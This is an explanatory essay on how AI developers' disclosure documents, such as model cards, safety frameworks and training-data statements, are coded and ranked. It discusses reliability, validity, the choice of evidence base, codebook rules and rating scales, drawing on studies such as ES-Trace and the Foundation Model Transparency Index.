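# Reliability of Scoring AI Disclosure Documents

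## What it means to score a disclosure document

An AI disclosure document is any text in which an AI developer reports on its models or practices. Some developers write these documents voluntarily and others because a law requires it, and the documents differ so much in form, length and purpose that they are hard to compare directly. Researchers, regulators and ranking projects therefore ask the same questions of every document, turn the answers into numbers and compare the numbers. The reliability of these scores depends on the choices scorers make when turning text into numbers, and published rankings usually leave out most of those choices.

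### The main kinds of document

The most common kind of disclosure document is the model card, which describes a single model's training, performance, intended uses and known limits. Developers write model cards mainly for people who will download the model or build on it. A system card covers more. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a standard system card in which developers would list security flaws and safety hazards, along with the fixes in each version, for both their own staff and outside readers. In practice, the large developers use both names for the safety report they publish with a new model.

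A frontier safety framework is a company policy on how to identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from advanced models. It mostly concerns the future, whereas a model card records what the company did with one model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The readers are the public and, increasingly, regulators, since EU and Californian rules now refer to these frameworks.

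AI developers publish training-data statements because laws require them. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes the six-page template for this summary, which has one section on the provider and the model, one on the sources of data and one on how the provider processed the data. California has a similar law, AB 2013, and companies have responded to it in very different ways. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, while Anthropic tried to address every item the law lists.

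Securities filings are written for investors. Before a company first sells stock to the public, it must file a form called an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including a section on risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little there about risks to people other than investors. Anthropic does warn in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a coder looking for any mention of catastrophic risk would find one, but Chakravorti's objection could still stand.

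Developers also report directly to regulators. For example, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU AI Act give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Outside researchers can score these reports only if someone also publishes them.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2018. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as of October 2022. They found cards in 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, and used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. A training section appeared in 74.3% of cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an environmental impact section in 2.0%. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched the template of an automatic model-building tool, so software had apparently written most of them. A "yes" for environmental impact therefore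 reflects the developer's choice of software more than any decision to disclose.

Later projects grade how thoroughly a document covers each item, as well as whether the item appears. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rates 100 Hugging Face cards at three levels of completeness. The number of formats has also grown. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen earlier formats and related tools, including audit cards and evaluation factsheets, and add their own. They applied the new format to 635 benchmarks, the tests on which developers report results, and the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete.

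### From text to rank

Scorers start with a construct, the property they want the score to measure, such as transparency or strength of commitment. They then define the evidence base, the set of documents and versions that a coder (the person or language model assigning the codes) may use for one developer or model. *ES-Trace* (2026), a method for auditing what developers of code-generating models disclose about how they source their data, makes the evidence base an explicit setting. The narrowest scope allows only the model card, and wider ones also allow documents the card refers to.

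The coder uses this evidence to answer a fixed list of questions. Each question is called a field, or in some indexes an indicator or a criterion. The coder records each answer as a code, such as yes or no, or a level from 0 to 3. The codebook contains the written rules for which code to assign to which text. Adding up the codes, usually with weights, gives a total, and sorting the totals gives a rank.

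The study of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues shows how much scoring condenses documents. They scored one framework from each of twelve companies, more than 100 pages in total. They coded each company on 65 fields, using a scale from 0% to 100%, which produced 780 codes. They then used weighted averages to calculate a total for each company, ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

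Meta, at 21%, ranks one place above Google DeepMind, at 20%. If all 65 fields carried equal weight, moving a single code from the bottom of the scale to the top would shift a company's total by about 1.5 points, roughly the gap between the two. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two rankings measure different constructs, so they can differ even if neither project miscoded anything. Stelling and colleagues credited only explicit commitments in the frameworks, and they note that other assessments also consider safety research and model cards.

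A dispute about a score can therefore be about the concept being scored or about how the scorers measured it. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends keeping these arguments apart. People with no experience of coding documents can contribute to a debate over whether "transparency" should include the working conditions of data labelers, because that is a question about the concept. It is a technical question whether a codebook's scoring rules and aggregation formula capture the agreed definition.

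### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is the degree to which repeated coding of the same material gives the same codes. Validity is the degree to which the codes measure what the scorers claim to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses a similar definition of validity from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, who consider a measurement valid when its scores accurately reflect the concept as the researchers have defined it.

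A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are repeatable but wrong. This is systematic error, which pushes every reading in the same direction. Random error scatters readings, as when a tired coder overlooks a sentence in one document and misreads a sentence in another. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, liken reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias.

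Suppose 20 developers each publish a system card, and one field records whether an outside party tested the model before release. Eight cards disclose such testing, six describe outside testing only after release, and six mention none. Coders A and B use a codebook whose criterion is "external testing", with no mention of timing, so both credit 14 cards. Coders C and D use a codebook that specifies testing before release, but they work hastily. Each misses one real disclosure (a false negative) and credits one that is not there (a false positive), and the four errors are on four different cards.

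| | Coders A and B | Coders C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Cards on which the pair agree | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct codes, each coder | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Share of cards credited (true share: 40%) | 70% | 40% |

A and B look like the better pair on agreement alone, and anyone who published their results would report that 70% of developers disclose outside testing before release. A third coder using the same codebook would confirm that figure, as would another hundred cards with the same mix of testing before and after release. Finding the mistake requires comparing the codes with reference codes, which are human codes carefully checked against the question the field is supposed to answer.

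C and D arrive at the right share partly by luck, since each wrongly credits one card and misses another, and the two errors cancel out. If only one card in 50 contained the disclosure, coders would have far more chances to credit it wrongly than to miss it, and careless coding would push the share up. Validity still requires some reliability, because codes that change with every reading cannot measure anything stable in the document. But even high agreement does not prove that the codes are valid.

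### Disclosure, specificity and practice

Readers may interpret the same score as a measure of whether a developer discloses something, how specific the disclosure is, or whether the practice behind it is good. For example, a hypothetical system card might say, "Before release, outside experts tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and we addressed their findings as appropriate."

For a disclosure field, the coder records whether the developer reports outside testing before release, and the sentence counts as a yes. For a specificity field, the coder might give one point each for naming the testers, the risks they examined, the access they had and the results. The sentence gets one point out of four, for mentioning "dangerous capabilities", though a strict coder would give none because that phrase hardly names a risk. For a practice field, the coder would judge whether the testing was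 good enough to find serious problems. The only defensible code is "cannot tell", because the developer could have written the same sentence about a team that had full access for two months or a consultant who had an afternoon. If the codebook has no "cannot tell" option, the coder has to guess.

Companies can mention AI risk far more often than they describe it in specific terms. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies, in sectors from finance to food and water. It sorted statements about AI risk into three levels. Boilerplate statements could appear unchanged in almost any report. Moderate statements name an area of risk, such as AI regulation, but give no mechanism or remedy. Substantive statements describe a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets,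 such as a company allocating £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a given date. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, and 4.3% did so substantively, so counting mentions gives a result almost ten times as high as counting substantive statements. The 4.3% figure is approximate, because Jaworski and Sutton call the boundary between moderate and substantive subjective. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern of growing but often generic disclosure in the annual filings of US companies, but did not measure the boilerplate systematically.

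Neither figure measures how well the companies manage AI. Jaworski and Sutton stress that a company that reports little may have missed a risk, chosen not to disclose one, or may use little AI. They found passages tagged as describing actual harm from AI in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and attribute this to where companies report incidents rather than to incidents being rare.

A safety framework's score can also misrepresent a company's actual practices. Stelling and colleagues note that, as a measure of practice, the score will be too low for a company with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and too high for one with detailed promises but poor follow-through. Their example of the latter is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold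 is too high to catch anything.

Stelling and colleagues say they assess the presence of commitments and not their quality, but their scale does not keep strictly to this distinction. The 25% criterion calls for "limited information", which a coder can check in the framework itself. The 90% criterion is "Implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". A coder who has only the framework cannot observe implementation and will probably infer it from the amount of detail, so high scores would then measure how specific the framework is rather than what is done in practice.

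Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) introduced an annual ranking of developers in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They warn that "Transparency does not equate to responsibility", and that companies can treat transparency as a game. A developer could earn the point for disclosure by adding the invented sentence to a system card, which would take a minute. Earning the points for specificity would take more effort, or a lie that someone could check.

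### Who uses the scores

Different users need different things from a score. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) write in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors want financial information about a company to allocate capital, while governments want to know about effects on society to make policy and enforce rules. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use assessments like theirs to judge whether frameworks meet legal requirements. They also expect companies that build products on a model to use the assessments to understand the risks they inherit. Developers can look up the fields on which they lost points. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the first edition of the index also influenced the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act.

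A regulator enforcing a duty to publish can base a decision on a disclosure code if the code is correct. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know what the developers actually do, so a high disclosure score is at most a reason to ask the developer for the test reports. The consequences of a coding error also depend on its type. If a coder credits a developer with outside testing that never took place, the hospital may skip a test of its own. If a coder overlooks a real disclosure, the developer may lose the contract or have to answer a regulator's questions about a document it has already published.

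## Deciding which documents count as evidence

Before coding starts, the scorer has to choose which model to score, which documents count as evidence, and how to record a disclosure that the coder cannot find. Recording it as zero lowers the total, while recording it as missing leaves the field out of the total. These choices can reorder a ranking even if the coders make no mistakes.

### An experiment with four scopes

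*ES-Trace* measured how much scores depend on which documents count as evidence. It scored 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, data workers' wages and carbon emissions. It collected 77 documents: model cards, technical papers, cards describing datasets or publishers, and pages from GitHub. A language model then scored the documents on each aspect from 0 to 5, giving higher scores to more specific and checkable disclosures.

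The researchers scored each model at four scopes. The narrowest contained only the model card. The second added the publisher's own documents that the card lists in its metadata, a block of machine-readable labels. The third added the publisher's documents that the card links to in its text, and the fourth added documents by other organizations. The researchers followed links in the card but not links in the documents they reached.

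The mean score rose from 1.77 with the card alone to 2.58, then 2.71 and finally 2.82. The share of cases in which a model had no evidence on an aspect fell from 55% to 34%. Most of the gain came from the metadata links, which a program can follow. Scores could only go up, because the researchers gave each model the highest score that any of its documents earned on an aspect. The gains varied widely between model families and changed their order. The table shows five of the ten families.

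| Model family | Model card only | Plus the publisher's linked documents | Plus other organizations' documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 2.58 (1st) | 4.05 (1st) | 4.05 (2nd) |
| CodeGemma | 2.35 (2nd) | 2.60 (5th) | 2.60 (5th) |
| Phi | 2.19 (3rd) | 2.46 (6th) | 2.46 (6th) |
| Granite | 1.63 (6th) | 2.90 (4th) | 4.25 (1st) |
| Kimi | 1.10 (9th) | 1.10 (10th) | 1.10 (10th) |

IBM's Granite models reached first place because of dataset cards that other organizations wrote. For example, both Granite models scored 5 on working conditions at the widest scope. The only document that scored above 2 on that aspect was NVIDIA's card for HelpSteer, a dataset for which NVIDIA hired the contractor Scale AI. IBM therefore got full marks for NVIDIA's account of Scale AI's workers. That is reasonable if the score measures what a user can find out about the people behind a model, but not if it measures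 how open IBM is.

CodeGemma may have fallen to fifth because of a collection error. The program that searched the cards' text for links missed CodeGemma's technical report, so the report didn't count at any scope.

The choice of which documents to count also reversed the trend over time. The researchers compared 16 pairs of successive releases and counted any change of three or more points on an aspect as large. Using model cards alone, they found 14 large falls and 7 large rises, which suggests that developers were disclosing less with each release. Using all the linked documents, they found 7 large falls and 16 large rises. Two of those rises came from a paper that does not describe the model being scored, but removing them still leaves twice as many rises as falls.

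Of the 21 large score changes found using model cards alone, only 4 were still large when the widest set of documents was scored. One likely reason is that developers rewrite their cards between releases and move material into papers. Score changes were more closely related to the amount of rewriting than to the number of releases between two models.

A card-only audit can also miss a real decline in disclosure. None of the four OLMo model cards mentions emissions, so a coder reading only the cards would record no change. The developers' technical reports give emissions of about 70 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the first OLMo model and 154 tonnes for OLMo 2, but no figure for OLMo 3.

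### Attaching a document to the right model

A model card may link to a document that describes a different model. The *ES-Trace* team therefore checked which model and which release each linked document describes, and found several mismatches:

- **Wrong size.** The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that gives emissions for the two smaller StarCoder2 models and promises a figure for the 15B model later. The researchers found no such figure, but the 15B model still received a 5 for emissions.
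- **Changed page.** The cards of two older Qwen models link to GitHub pages that have since changed names and now describe Qwen3.
- **Wrong release.** BigCode describes StarCoder and StarCoder2 on the same organization card. StarCoder received credit on licensing for a passage about StarCoder2's training data, which includes code with no license. The developers trained StarCoder itself only on permissively licensed code.
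- **Conflicting documents.** Meta reports 65.3 tonnes of emissions in the Code Llama 34B card and 228.55 tonnes in the paper. The card covers nine models, and Meta updated the paper after it had trained twelve.

These errors barely affect the averages. Excluding the evidence from other sizes of the same model lowers the mean at the third scope from 2.71 to 2.70, and excluding the changed pages and an unrelated paper lowers it to 2.69. But a company deciding whether to use StarCoder2-15B would look at that model's score, where the error is large. One bad link can also affect several models at once. Of the 158 scores that rose when the researchers added the publishers' own documents, 64 depended entirely on eight documents that two or more of the models share.

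The choice of version also affects how safety frameworks are scored. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. A coder working from the draft would credit xAI with thresholds that the company had dropped.

### Zero or missing

Suppose a developer discloses 30 of the 100 items on a list and says nothing about the rest. The developer gets 30% if the scorer codes the other 70 as zero, but 100% if the scorer treats them as missing and averages the remaining fields, which rewards the developer for staying silent. Zero is the right code for a blank when the field measures disclosure, provided the scorer has searched the whole evidence base. If the field measures practice, the blank should be coded as "missing", because the scorer can't tell from silence what the developer does.

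It is often unclear whether a coder has searched everything. Developers arrange their model cards so differently that *AI Transparency Atlas* counted 947 section names, including 97 for information about usage. A coder who looks only under "Intended use" will miss many disclosures. Software can make a similar mistake. *ES-Trace* describes a tool that recorded the link to the OLMo 2 paper without reading it, and so listed energy use as missing even though the paper reports 131 megawatt-hours.

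*ES-Trace* separates several kinds of blank in its data. In 82 cases, the team's search of a technical paper returned no relevant paragraph and a second keyword check of the full text also found nothing, so they coded a zero. They left out nine cases in which the keywords appeared only in a heading or the list of references, and two in which the language model failed to give an answer. The last two both concerned the transparency of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the team tested how much they affected the results. The mean for transparency on model cards was 4.79 without them, and would have been 4.42 if both were zeros or 4.81 if both were fives. A range like this is easy to calculate, and readers can use it to judge whether the missing codes matter.

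A score of zero can also overstate what a document shows. Stelling and colleagues give 0% when a framework does not mention a criterion, and they define that score as also meaning there is "no evidence that the Provider has considered" it. The framework alone shows only that the criterion is not mentioned. Reuel and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by printing the number of missing fields beside each completeness score. They assign no grades or rankings.

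Developers explain some of the blanks in their disclosures. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 fields in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. This acknowledgment is better evidence for a zero than a failed search. The Index also awards a point to a developer that says it lacks a piece of information and names the company that holds it, such as a cloud provider with the energy figures, but gives a zero to a developer that lacks the same information and says nothing.

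### Asking companies for evidence

In 2023, the Index team searched the web for public information about each company. A year later, they asked the companies to write reports covering all 100 fields. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that their own search could miss information, took a lot of work, and often turned up indirect statements that were hard to score. The reports also gave companies a chance to publish things for the first time. The 14 participating companies released new information on an average of 16.6 fields each, which raised their average score by 14.2 points, to 58.

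Whether those points belong in the score is debatable. The companies did become more transparent, since the information is now public. But the score then partly measures the effect of the Index, so a reader who wants to know what companies disclose without prompting needs the lower figure. Bommasani and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether information counts as transparent if a careful search would not find it.

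In 2025, the team contacted 23 companies, but only seven wrote reports. Stanford CRFM (2025), which runs the Index, lists them as AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. These companies had at least four weeks to answer the questions and could consult their own staff. The team wrote reports for another six companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these reports, the team used only official sources, such as company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, and searched for information with the help of an AI agent.

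Each company received a score for one flagship model, but the published list does not always specify the exact model. Stanford CRFM names a single model for some companies, such as Mistral Medium 3, and only a generation for others, such as Claude 4 or Qwen 3. The choice of flagship can by itself determine the value of a field, such as whether a model's weights are openly available, which was true of Mistral's 2024 flagship but not its 2025 one.

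After scoring the reports, the team sent all 13 companies their results and invited corrections. According to Wan and colleagues, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 fields each, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. Most of the changes came from the companies' responses, and a few came from the team applying its criteria more consistently. The final average was 40.69, so almost a quarter of it came from this round. The average gain is larger than the gap between Google, at 41, and OpenAI, at 35.

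The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons: these companies could supply information the team had no way to find, and companies that decline to write a report may be less open in general. To test the second explanation, they compared scores on six fields the team could check without a company's help, such as whether the model's weights are open. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

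This gap looks much smaller than the gap in total scores, partly because every company earned the points for two of the six fields, terms of use and a change log. On the other four fields the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, so the companies without their own reports score about 40% lower even where the team needed no help. A general lack of openness, rather than who wrote the report, may therefore explain much of the difference in total scores. Four fields and 13 companies are too few to settle the question, and it would be risky to assume that the Index measured cooperative and silent companies in the same way.

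### Reading only one kind of document

Stelling and colleagues, who carried out their study at the organization SaferAI, made the opposite choice. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, used all of a company's public documents. For the new one, they read only safety frameworks and gave three reasons:

- A framework is a formal commitment to an ongoing practice, while a model card or research paper may describe something a company did once. Anthropic published research on open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022, for instance, but the company may have stopped doing it since.
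- Some companies publish far more than others, so reading everything could favor the larger ones.
- Model cards vary in depth even within one company, which makes it hard to score them consistently.

Even after limiting the evidence to frameworks, Stelling and colleagues had to choose between two Anthropic documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. They used version 2.2 of the policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed, so the score describes a policy that the company has since replaced. The scorers were also not equally independent of every company. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The researchers disclose this, and readers should take it into account.

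The argument for a wide evidence base is that developers put the same information in different places. In *ES-Trace*, looking beyond the model cards raised the score of Microsoft's Phi models by only 0.27 points, while IBM's own documents alone raised Granite's by 1.27. Scoring only model cards therefore puts IBM at a disadvantage, even though the same rule applies to both companies. The argument for a narrow base is that a wide one favors companies with large publications staffs, which give coders more text in which to find something to credit, and cooperative companies, which can add more material on request.

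I think the choice of documents should depend on what the score is meant to measure. Every company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework, so frameworks serve roughly the same purpose for each company, and reading only frameworks is a sensible way to compare commitments. Model cards have no such common purpose, and a score meant to show what the public can learn about a model should include the documents its model card links to.

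### Recording the evidence base

Other people need to be able to reconstruct whichever scope a scorer chooses. The *ES-Trace* team downloaded all their documents on 27 August 2026 and recorded a checksum for each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A scorer can do the same and keep a record for each code. The example below shows a possible record for StarCoder2-15B's emissions.

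| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model and size | StarCoder2-15B |
| Scope, fixed before coding | Model card and the publisher's own documents it links to |
| Document and saved copy | StarCoder2 paper, downloaded 27 August 2026, with checksum |
| How the coder reached it | Metadata link on the model card |
| What the document describes | Emissions of the two smaller models only |
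| Code and reason | 0: searched all documents in scope, no figure for this model |
| Company input | None (otherwise, the code before and after) |

The coder enters zero for a disclosure field only after searching every document in scope and confirming that none contains the disclosure for the model in question. If a document would not open or the search failed, the coder enters "missing" and gives the reason. The scorer should also recalculate the totals with a narrower scope and without any information that companies supplied during scoring. If two developers change places in the ranking, the published version should show them as too close to separate.

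## Turning text into fields and scales

If coders have only a field name, such as "external testing", each coder has to decide who counts as external, what counts as a test and when the test has to take place. A codebook entry defines these points in advance, so that coders know what to look for in the documents.

### What goes into a codebook entry

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave every field a name, a one-line definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. The notes can determine whether a developer earns the point. The data retention field is defined as whether the developer discloses a policy for keeping and deleting data. OpenAI earned the point, but Anthropic did not, because its policy leaves unclear how a deletion request affects the training data for current and future models. A coder who had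 read only the definition would probably have credited both.

Examples help coders, but they can also influence how companies write their disclosures. In 2025 the Index team included example disclosures in the reporting template for the first time, and companies' answers became more uniform. Almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of the examples. Uniform answers are easier to code, but a developer can copy an example's format without adding much substance.

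An entry also needs a unit of text, exclusions, borderline cases and rules for awkward answers. The entry below is for a disclosure field called "outside evaluation before release".

| Part of the entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer report that someone outside the company tested this model for risks before its public release? |
| Unit of text | One sentence or table row, read with its paragraph and heading. One qualifying passage anywhere in the evidence base is enough. |
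| Evidence for a 1 | All four conditions hold: an outside party ran the test, on this model or a pre-release version of it, to look for risks, before release. |
| Exclusions | Tests by the company's own staff, tests of an earlier model, benchmarks the company ran itself, and bug bounties that opened after release. |
| Borderline cases | A paid outside firm counts if it ran the test itself. Contractors on the company's own team do not count. Testing reported in the past tense counts as pre-release if the company published the document by release day. The text need not name the tester. |
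| Not applicable | Only if the company has not released the model. |
| "We do not know" | 0, because a company should know whether it gave outsiders access before release. |
| Discretionary wording | 0 for "may", "where appropriate" or "plan to", with the flag "intention only". |
| What to record | The passage, the document and its version, and for a 0, the condition that failed. |

Here is how the entry applies to four invented passages. A red team is a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses.

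| Passage | Code | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Two outside laboratories tested a near-final version of the model for biological and cyber risks in March, two months before release." | 1 | A pre-release version counts, and the testers can be anonymous. |
| "We may invite external experts to evaluate our models before release where appropriate." | 0 | Intention only. |
| "Our red team, which includes contract chemists, spent six weeks probing the model before launch." | 0 | Contractors on the company's own team do not count. |
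| "The UK AI Security Institute has carried out an independent safety evaluation of the model." | 1 in a release-day system card, 0 if only a later revision has it | The date of the document. |

A coder who has only the field name could reasonably credit all four passages, but with the entry, the coder credits two, or just one if nobody saved the release-day version of the last card.

Scorers could also adopt the opposite rule on contract chemists. The Index has a field for the parties a developer has contracted to evaluate risks, so payment alone doesn't disqualify a tester there. The entry above depends on who ran the test, on the view that outside evaluation is valuable mainly because the company does not control it. A scorer who changes this rule halfway through has to recode every finished document. Trying the entry on ten or so documents first, and adding each disagreement to the borderline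 cases, takes less work.

One code also cannot cover the whole subject of external testing. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, has six questions on external testing before deployment. The Transparency Index has two fields, and by their one-line definitions a developer earns both points by disclosing who the evaluators were, so it would earn neither for the passage about two unnamed laboratories.

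### Not applicable, unknown and "may consider"

"Not applicable" removes a field from a developer's total, so coders should use it only when the developer states that the condition the field depends on is absent. For example, the Index has a field for the name of a developer's web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Coders can mark this field "not applicable" if the developer says it does no crawling, but not if it just doesn't mention crawling.

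"We do not know" is harder to score. The Index gives the point to developers that name whoever holds the missing information, and generally also to developers that are barred by contract from disclosing it, provided they are clear about the contract. This is fair to developers that depend on suppliers, but it means a point no longer shows whether the public has the information. IBM and Writer scored 80% and 100% on usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Both companies had said that they lack usage information from the businesses that deploy their models, and credit for such answers probably explains part of their scores. A separate code for "unknown, holder named" would let readers count these answers either way.

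Discretionary wording needs different scoring rules in different documents. "We may invite external experts" scores zero in a model card, because it doesn't report anything that happened, but counts as a weak commitment in a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" below "we will" because one purpose of a framework is to commit to practices before risks appear, so that outsiders can examine them. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major actions such as pausing development. Scoring such phrases lower helps explain why Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind, whose framework has more of them, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

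The codebook should tell coders to apply the rule by identifying the action, then asking whether the company could skip it without breaking its promise. Coders cannot apply the rule by searching for "may" and "will". "We will consider pausing" commits the company only to thinking about a pause. "We will pause if we judge the risk to be severe" sounds firm, but the company decides what is severe. "We may not deploy a model above this threshold" could be a prohibition or a remark about what might happen.

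It also helps to give the strength of a commitment its own field. A coder could enter 0 for no commitment, 1 if the company keeps full discretion, 2 if it commits to act when a checkable condition occurs, and 3 if it commits to act in every case. On SaferAI's single scale, a long, detailed paragraph full of "may" could get the same code as one short, firm promise, and readers could not tell from the code which one the company wrote.

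### Broad wording and empty statements

If a field is broad enough, a developer can satisfy it with an uninformative statement. In earlier editions of the Index, a developer earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues explain that this rewarded descriptions as broad as "text generation", which every language model can do.

For the 2025 edition, the Index team required a list of the capabilities that the developer "specifically optimized for during post-training", the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Seven of the 13 companies met this standard. The others tended to list things their models do well without saying whether they had trained for them. The team also set a clear standard for its reproducibility fields, which had lacked one. A developer now has to publish the code and prompts for an evaluation.

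The stricter rule on capabilities covers what the developer trained the model to do, whereas the old rule covered what the model can do. Under the stricter rule, a developer could publish a careful account of abilities that emerged without targeted training and get no credit for it. When scorers tighten a field, they should check that the new rule still addresses the original question.

One way to test whether a field is worded too broadly is to write the least informative sentence that would still earn the point. If that sentence would be true of every developer, the field needs another condition.

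### Four scales

The Index scores each field 0 or 1, which suits Bommasani and colleagues' aim of making each field "concrete, specific, and decidable". The score shows whether a disclosure meets a fixed standard, but not by how much it passes or fails. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training a model on 768 NVIDIA A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips. In 2025, it reported "about 1,500 processors" for its new model, with a rough 60:40 split between NVIDIA and Google. The second answer is less precise, but it received the same score. Coders will disagree over disclosures that meet most of the conditions, and each time their scores will differ by a full point.

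**SaferAI's seven-level scale.** Stelling and colleagues score each of their 65 criteria at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. They put the levels closer together at the ends because they think telling a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than separating the middle levels. This suits safety frameworks, where most scores are low. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on identifying new kinds of risk, and a coarser scale might have shown only zeros.

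Every criterion has a checklist. To meet the one on risk tolerance, a framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each domain, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyber risks. A description of a scenario is also acceptable. But the general definitions of the seven levels do not specify how much of a checklist a framework must satisfy to reach each one. A score of 25% means "partially addressed with limited information", and 50% means "moderately addressed with decent information". Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between these two levels "is not always sharp" and that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

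The step from 25% to 50% is also one of the largest on the scale. If all 65 criteria carried equal weight, a coder who chose 50% instead of 25% on ten of them would raise a company's total by 3.8 points. That is more than the gap of about three points between Meta, in fourth place, and Amazon, in seventh.

SaferAI's scoring process reduces this problem but does not remove it. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, on governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team revised scores until few disagreements remained. The team published quotations and reasons for all 780 codes, more than 100,000 words in total, so readers can challenge any code. But because the reviewers started from an existing score, readers cannot see how often two people would have chosen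 the same level independently.

**ES-Trace: five questions in order.** For each aspect of ethical sourcing, the coder answers these questions and stops at the first "no":

1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it say more than that the aspect exists or that the developer considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could someone outside the document identify it?
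5. Does it provide something checkable, such as a link, a figure or a named document?

The score is the number of "yes" answers, from 0 to 5. Coders must quote a passage to support each "yes", so a reader can find the exact step where two coders disagreed. *ES-Trace* also has its own versions of the last three questions for each aspect and lists what each aspect excludes.

A developer that documented low wages precisely could score 5 on fair wages, since the scale rates the disclosure and not the practice. Because the coder stops at the first "no", the score leaves out any information relevant to later questions. If the passage about two laboratories included a figure for how often the model refused dangerous requests, it would still fail the fourth question, since nobody could identify the laboratories. Coders may also disagree about what "it" refers to in that question, because a reader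 can easily identify biological risks without being able to identify the tester.

*AI Transparency Atlas* rates disclosures as absent, mentioned or detailed. These three levels are quick to apply and separate a heading with one vague sentence from a real account. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65% of the 100 Hugging Face cards examined, but often only superficially. However, "detailed" covers everything from one useful number to a full report, and coders will disagree about where it begins. When the team rated the 100 cards, "detailed" meant "specific details, metrics, or actionable content", but in their later automated scoring it meant "substantive, specific, and actionable information". A single test result could be enough under the first definition, which uses "or", but might not be under the second, which uses "and". The paper also gives no point value for "mentioned", so a reader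 who has the labels cannot recalculate a total.

The next table shows plausible codes for the four invented passages on each type of scale. The yes-or-no codes follow the worked entry, and the institute passage is assumed to come from a release-day card. Where a cell has two codes, careful coders could disagree.

| Passage | Worked entry | SaferAI levels | ES-Trace questions | Atlas levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
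| Two unnamed laboratories | 1 | 25% or 50% | 3 | Mentioned or detailed |
| May invite experts | 0 | 10% | 1 | Mentioned |
| Contract chemists | 0 | 0% or 25% | 0 or 3 | Absent or mentioned |
| Named institute | 1 | 10% or 25% | 4 | Mentioned |

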